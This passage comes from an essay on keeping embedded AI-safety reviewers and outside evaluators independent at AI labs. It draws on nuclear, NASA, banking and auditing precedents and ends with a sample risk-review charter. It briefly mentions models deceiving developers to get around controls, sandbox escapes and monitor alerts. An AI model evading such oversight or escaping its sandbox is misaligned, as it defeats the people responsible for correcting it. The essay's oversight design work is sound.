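All three former employees see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, and argue that they make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access. The three know the company well but have a grievance against it, so their judgement of its motives deserves some caution, but their description of the terms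 largely matches what the evaluators have published.

Evaluators employed by an outside organization should be more willing to report a problem than reviewers whose next promotion depends on the company. But they have to notice the problem first, and a list of approved contacts makes that harder. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. How much the list limits them will depend heavily on how often and how quickly OpenAI agrees.

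### What evaluators have found so far

For the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research initially had two days at OpenAI but ended up with six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

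The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If all three were there every day, they had a total of 18 person-days on site. Apollo's six people will have about 500 if they work full time for four months, nearly 30 times as many. That increase is a substantial improvement, though OpenAI's November terms are disappointing compared with what Altman promised.

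The most informative result so far comes from an arrangement at Anthropic that began before the pledges. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's evidence included test results for unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

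Inside access led METR to a higher figure than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with one of its models. METR said the difference came from including newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

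METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A company might prefer to leave the second point out of a report on its own models. The finding about speed was a weaker test of METR's freedom, since Amodei was already arguing that AI development was moving too fast.

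Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

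McCandlish's argument is plausible here because some of the evidence for the risk would also show people how to increase it. But withholding that evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusion rests largely on hidden evidence, but that doesn't help them judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR says that much of it was open to several interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

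McCandlish said this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. It therefore doesn't show how METR's newer October terms work. Those terms allow only limited redactions, but these can include some details of model architecture, which could also help a competitor. If Anthropic redacted a similar report as heavily under those terms, the limit would have little effect.

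Evaluators have published very little that clearly comes from the newer arrangements. On 23 November, METR's list of updates included two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, but METR described neither as resulting from the employee-level access. The list omits the acceleration assessment, so it isn't a complete record. At OpenAI, Transluce's six weeks don't begin until early December, so a report is unlikely before the middle of January.

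### Access instead of pay

METR and Transluce refuse the companies' money, which removes the most obvious source of pressure. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no compensation for its work with AI developers, although the developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Refusing payment matters because factory auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access and for future invitations.

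METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the non-public information OpenAI redacted, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report.

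Examiners at the New York Fed reasoned in much the same way when they worried that Goldman Sachs would tell them less if they pushed too hard. This reasoning isn't obviously wrong, since the public may learn less overall if a blunt report means that no company ever invites investigators again. But it applies to every report, and each time it is a reason to soften something. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar point to Reuters when she said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

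Apollo is dependent in the same way, though to a lesser degree. On 29 September it argued that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later it accepted much less access and called the pilot an ambitious first step. Refusing might have gained it nothing, because OpenAI could have chosen another organisation or none. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

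Transluce has gone further by promising to publish what access it requests, what OpenAI approves or declines, and how each refusal affects its conclusions. This gives Transluce some leverage that doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill, because refusing a request could now hurt OpenAI's reputation. Outsiders will also be able to count the refusals when the report appears. A single refused request for another team's source code would mean little, but several refusals about the same incident would be hard to justify by saying the requests were out of scope.

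## Which rules keep an embedded reviewer independent?

An embedded reviewer's independence depends on rules that his own company writes and could change, because he usually can't publish anything. Transluce, by contrast, can embarrass OpenAI by publishing a list of refused requests. Banks, nuclear regulators and NASA have tried most of the obvious rules, and each rule works better against some of the ways a reviewer can be captured than others.

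### Who sets the reviewer's pay

If the research lead has no say in the reviewer's pay, appraisal or next posting, the reviewer has less to gain from softening a report. This safeguard has the best evidence, because a randomised trial tested something similar.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, at 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors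 earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest ones. That is modest, but few studies of reviewers show any effect on the harm itself. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the rules probably did more than attract honest people.

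The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central pool. A company that only moves its reviewers onto the risk function's payroll may improve less. To copy the whole arrangement, the head of risk would also assign reviewers to teams and have someone repeat a random sample of each reviewer's checks. The trial is also mostly evidence about rewards, because the auditors could get accurate readings.

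American bank rules apply the same idea one level up. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines for those with at least $50 billion in assets. The guidelines bar business unit executives from overseeing the risk function. They also require the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, pay and removal of the chief risk executive, who has unrestricted access to the board. An AI company needs some version of this, because a reviewer isn't well protected if the head of risk earns a bonus for launching the model on time.

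In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found that American banks with stronger and more independent risk functions before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it. Their measure of strength included the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Cautious banks may have been more willing to pay for a strong risk officer, so this is weaker evidence than the trial.

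The main drawback is that the head of risk sees little of the reviewer's daily work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces the same problem with its resident inspectors, who work full time at nuclear power plants. According to the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, managers should talk to the residents at each site several times a week. They watch each inspector at work at least once a year if practicable, and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", so an inspector who distrusts every engineer also fails to meet the standard.

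Senior NRC managers also ask the plants for feedback about their inspectors. This can expose a rude or careless inspector, but it also gives the plant some influence over the inspector's appraisal. The managers therefore have to check that a complaint is valid before acting on it. An AI company could ask the research lead whether the reviewer's findings were accurate, but not whether the reviewer was easy to work with.

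A safety champion is harder to protect because her research manager still decides her pay. The head of risk could write the part of her appraisal that covers champion work, but her manager could outweigh it by marking her research poorly.

### Fixed terms and social rules

Moving a reviewer to another team weakens their social ties and puts them among people with different assumptions. The NRC limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant. Congress worried in 1980 that inspectors would lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff, and a limit on tours was part of the response, according to NRC (1999). The limit was five years in 1983, rose to seven in 1997, and rose to ten in September 2025.

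Rotation replaces reviewers who know a site with reviewers who have to learn it. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) estimated that a resident inspector needs one to two years to learn a plant fully. An inspector who served the full five years under a five-year limit would therefore spend 20–40% of that time below full proficiency, compared with 10–20% under a ten-year limit. GAO also warned that experienced inspectors might resign to avoid moving, and recommended a policy that would encourage moves without requiring them. The NRC had few ways to measure objectivity, but had concluded that residents generally weren't losing it.

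Many residents may have spent too little time at their sites rather than too much. In November 1997, residents had been at their current sites for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13, according to NRC (1997). By GAO's estimate, many of them were still learning the plant. These averages cover unfinished postings, so completed postings were longer. Still, turnover may have hurt inspections more than familiarity did.

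*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the NRC's commissioners approved the latest extension, to ten years, also because resident posts remained hard to fill. Hanson (2025), one of the commissioners, gave the same reason for his vote. Moving inspectors is also expensive. An NRC job notice offers residents who relocate a one-time payment of 15–50% of their pay, depending on the site. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not of how it affects objectivity.

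The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had already criticised the agency's inconsistent guidance on the limit. One set of guidance had a strict seven-year maximum, while another, from 2024, allowed exceptions. The office said such inconsistency can undermine confidence in the regulator's integrity and make conflicts of interest seem more likely. The NRC responded by dropping the strict maximum. Its staff argued that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity.

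One of those safeguards is presumably the rule that residents spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. In 2025 the NRC got a red rating, its worst, on a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". The NRC blamed that year's government shutdown and expected to recover in 2026. But the measure seems to track where inspectors have worked, not whether their judgement is sound, which is much harder to assess.

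It's therefore unclear whether tour limits have kept residents objective. When the NRC compared itself with other agencies, it found none that was concerned about its own employees' objectivity, and the most similar agency had abandoned tour limits. Those agencies may have had no problem with objectivity, or they may not have checked.

An AI company can rotate its reviewers much more cheaply, because a reviewer who changes teams doesn't have to move his family. But the company still loses knowledge with each rotation. If a reviewer takes six weeks to learn a team's work and stays for nine months, he spends about 15% of the posting learning. Some overlap with his successor would help. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025) lets the agency assign a new resident inspector up to 12 months before the old one leaves. An inspector also normally needs four years of other assignments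 before returning to a former site.

Rotation works badly if managers ignore what people know. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* cites a survey in which 19% of respondents did not feel that the NRC properly considered expertise and experience when it assigned residents. Its author, who once taught at the NRC, remembers the agency sending a new recruit with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor to learn about another. An AI company could make the same mistake by moving its best biology reviewer to a coding team because his nine-month rotation had ended.

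Rules about social contact can reduce the need for rotation. Under NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025), inspectors should talk to their managers and lawyers about any friendship with a plant employee. They shouldn't normally accept lifts to work or go to company parties, except in an official capacity. They may eat in the cafeteria if they pay the normal price, join an informal coffee club and take part in local sports or religious activities. An inspector may check a neighbour's routine work, but should ask for guidance before critically evaluating it.

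An AI company could easily copy the last rule. A ban on parties would be harder to justify, since an embedded reviewer learns a lot from casual conversation. The reviewer would only need to tell the head of risk about close friendships and let someone else handle serious findings about a friend.

### A written escalation path

An escalation path names the person the reviewer goes to when the research lead won't act, and gives that person a deadline. It can help only if someone has noticed the problem, and it helps most when the reviewer has noticed it but is reluctant to press it for the sake of his career or friendships. If the company requires him to report every unresolved dispute, the research lead has less reason to take a report personally. A path like this might have helped the Boeing representative who raised concerns about MCAS only with colleagues.

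NASA built one of the best-known versions of these rules after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the damage, but shuttle managers didn't pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff depended on the shuttle program for their funding. It recommended that NASA headquarters fund an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver of them.

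NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. A program manager who wants to accept a significant safety risk needs the agreement of the relevant authority and the consent of anyone whose life would be at risk. If the manager and the authority can't agree, they take the dispute up both chains of command together, if necessary to the office of NASA's Administrator. Meanwhile, the manager may go ahead at the program's risk.

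In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off its tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them. Neither man appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely in July, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. Unlike the engineers in 2003, the two men got their objections to the person who made the decision, and he openly took responsibility for it.

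The NRC has formal procedures for staff who disagree with a decision, including one called a Differing Professional Opinion. These procedures can be slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, recommended faster handling, ways to settle disputes without escalating them, and more effort on issues that matter more to safety. All three would suit an AI company, where resolving a dispute over a two-month training run may be pointless after six weeks.

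Someone outside the chain of command also needs to be able to examine the records. The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings of apparent violations at nuclear plants, and did not substantiate it. The supervisor and at least one inspector had sometimes disagreed, but in some cases the supervisor later accepted or acted on the inspector's view. One disputed finding had reached the plant only as an "observation" and remained unresolved, though the investigators saw no safety concern in it. Without an outside check, the inspectors might have kept believing there was a cover-up, or a real one might have gone undetected.

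The bank guidelines also require the risk function to tell the chief executive and the board whenever its view of a risk differs significantly from a business unit's. Senior people therefore learn about a disagreement even if the reviewer has given way, as people often do after repeated meetings. This takes up senior people's time, so a company shouldn't send them every argument about sample sizes.

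### Stop authority that lapses

Escalating a concern takes time, and a training run continues in the meantime unless someone can halt it. Giving the reviewer that authority makes it harder for a manager to win a dispute by delaying. But a halt can cost a team a lot of money, and a reviewer who orders them often may end up running the project. A company can limit both dangers by making each halt lapse after a few hours unless a senior person outside the research organisation confirms it.

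A short limit also makes it reasonable to stop on weaker evidence. Suppose a fault would set the team's training back three days, as one did at Anthropic in February 2026, and that stopping in time would save all three. A 24-hour halt is worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault is above one in three, but for a four-hour halt the threshold is about one in 18. The calculation counts only lost training time, so it understates the value of stopping when the fault could also harm people.

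The senior person has to be reachable, which means a rota for nights and weekends. If nobody answers, the run restarts by default. A default restart is tolerable when the worst outcome is wasted computing, but not when the model may have escaped its sandbox. In that case the activity should stay paused until someone shows that the alarm is false, which is close to OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts. NASA lets the manager proceed during a dispute, which would be a bad rule to copy here.

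Nobody seems to have tested a lapsing stop rule in a research team, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. Eight of the 12 company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) included conditions for halting development, but those conditions concern dangerous capabilities that a company can't yet make safe. They don't settle whether a reviewer can pause an ordinary run outside working hours.

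### Keeping design and approval apart

The reasoning that led a reviewer to design a flawed check may also keep him from seeing its flaws, and he may be reluctant to admit that his idea didn't work. A rule against approving work he helped design sends the decision to someone with neither problem.

Under a related rule, NRC inspectors must normally decline when a plant asks them to recommend a firm to help with a problem. After consulting a manager, they may point the plant to a trade directory, a professional society or another plant that has solved a similar problem. In an emergency, they may suggest a consultant if a manager approves and someone records the reasons. The rule exists because federal employees may not use their position to endorse a business, but it also keeps inspectors from judging a contractor they picked.

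The company has to define what counts as design, or a careful reviewer will stop giving advice. A reviewer who tells a researcher that the scoring program is receiving the model's reasoning has found a fault, and he can later check the repair. But if he writes the new code or chooses between possible repairs, he has helped design the repair, and another reviewer should approve the result.

The ban on reviewing work they helped design most often disqualifies the most helpful reviewers. If a reviewer handles three requests a week and helped design the work in one of them, a colleague who doesn't know the team must review that one. The team can make this less common by having a champion or another researcher design the repair. No study here measures how much the ban improves decisions, but it causes little disruption if reviewers seldom need to design anything.

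### A second reviewer for dangerous work

Rules on pay don't address the assumptions a reviewer comes to share with the team, and a fixed term addresses them only when it ends. A second reviewer can question them during the posting. The NRC normally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. But residents who share an office may come to share assumptions too, so the specialists who visit to inspect fire protection or engineering design provide a more independent check.

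Those visits are easier to cut than a permanent post. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials told CNN that the change wouldn't affect resident inspectors. If the NRC goes ahead, residents may keep their jobs, but fewer outsiders will be there to notice what they have stopped seeing. One NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found things the plants had missed, some significant for safety.

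A second reviewer adds more if she thinks differently from the first. In the earlier invented example, the embedded reviewer noticed 70% of serious problems. If the second reviewer is equally good and her mistakes are unrelated to his, she notices 70% of the problems he missed, and together they notice 91%. If he trained her and she notices only 20% of the problems he missed, together they notice 76%. She should therefore come from outside the team and read the evidence before his opinion.

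Two reviewers take roughly twice as much time, so a company can assign two only to work that could do severe or irreversible harm. The embedded reviewer will often decide which work that is. He could wrongly clear a risky project, as IBM's focal points could, so someone should also check a random sample of the cases he handled alone. The Gujarat auditors were more truthful when they knew someone might repeat their measurements, and a reviewer may well react the same way.

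### Protection from retaliation

The other safeguards make a good report more likely, but a reviewer also needs to know what will happen to him after he files it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives some protection to employees of companies that train the largest AI models. It covers those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries from losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

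The developer may not punish these employees for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. For most purposes, that means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

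An embedded reviewer almost certainly qualifies, since assessing risk is his job. A volunteer champion's case is less clear. She could argue that she is responsible for some of this work for four hours a week, but the company could reply that she is a researcher who volunteered to help. The company can largely settle the question by writing the responsibility into her job description. Embedded outside evaluators don't qualify in this role because the AI company doesn't employ them.

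Even a covered reviewer has no protection under SB 53 in most everyday disputes. A champion who complains that a scoring program receives the model's reasoning has found a serious fault, but it may not pose a specific danger of catastrophe. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, but that law doesn't help if the company's conduct is careless and still lawful.

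SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. Anonymity protects people less in a small team, where everyone can guess which colleague has been asking about the scorer. A company should therefore add its own rule for ordinary disputes. It could, for example, require someone outside the research organisation to approve any cut to an employee's pay, rating or duties for a year after that employee escalates a concern. An employee who is performing poorly might escalate something trivial to gain this protection, but a manager with good records could still get a cut approved.

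In the European Union, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Its safety chapter calls for companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that risk management works. These resemble the Three Lines Model with the board on top. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. Companies should give risk staff enough independence, money, information and computing power, and should not retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities.

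The code doesn't require companies to place anyone inside a research team, and a company can satisfy the part on responsibility with a short list of committees and executives. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the code and California's SB 53. It makes one of its companies responsible for complying with SB 53 and gives oversight of severe risks in Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It also lists employee reports as one way it may learn of an incident. The framework names no reviewers inside research teams, though OpenAI may describe such roles in unpublished documents. All 12 policies that METR compared included some form of accountability, but METR counts intentions to set up oversight as well as oversight that exists.

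### A charter for a team of forty

The charter below is for an invented team of 40 researchers with two champions and one embedded reviewer. At the rate in the earlier queueing example, the team makes 16 requests a week. The reviewer takes three so that he can answer quickly, and the champions take the other 13. At half an hour each, those 13 take up six and a half of the champions' combined eight hours a week. Even with only three requests a week, the reviewer would take more than a week to answer about one in seven, so overdue requests go to colleagues in the risk function.

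**Risk review charter**

1. The research lead answers for the team's risks. The embedded reviewer works for the head of risk, who sets his pay and next posting. He stays for nine months and spends the last one with his successor.
2. Each champion has four protected hours a week. Her job description makes her responsible for assessing and addressing the risk of critical safety incidents in the team's work. The head of risk writes that part of her appraisal.
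3. Decisions follow this table.

| Matter | Who decides | By when | Who hears of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change on the written checklist, such as more environments of an approved type | A champion who didn't work on it, after reading a sample of what the scorer receives | End of the next working day | The embedded reviewer, the same day |
| A new type of environment, a change to scoring, or the dismissal of a monitor's alert | The embedded reviewer | Five working days, then the risk function's shared pool takes over | The head of risk, who rules within one working day |
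| A new training method, wider access or weaker safeguards | The head of research, with the head of risk's written consent, after two reviewers report separately | Ten working days | The chief executive, who rules within two working days and tells the board's risk committee |
| A halt to a training run | The embedded reviewer | At once; it lapses after four hours unless the head of risk or the deputy on duty confirms it | The heads of risk and research, at once |
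| A suspected sandbox escape | Anyone on the team may stop the activity | At once; it stays stopped until the head of risk clears it | The chief executive, the same day |

4. Nobody approves work they helped to design. The risk function sends another reviewer.
5. Each month a reviewer from another team rechecks one in ten approvals, chosen at random.
6. The embedded reviewer logs every serious concern, the decision and the reason. The board's risk committee reads the list each quarter, including disagreements that people have since settled.
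7. Anyone may go straight to the head of risk, the board's risk committee or the authorities. For a year afterwards, the head of risk must approve any cut to that person's pay, rating or duties. If the complaint is about the head of risk, the committee decides instead.
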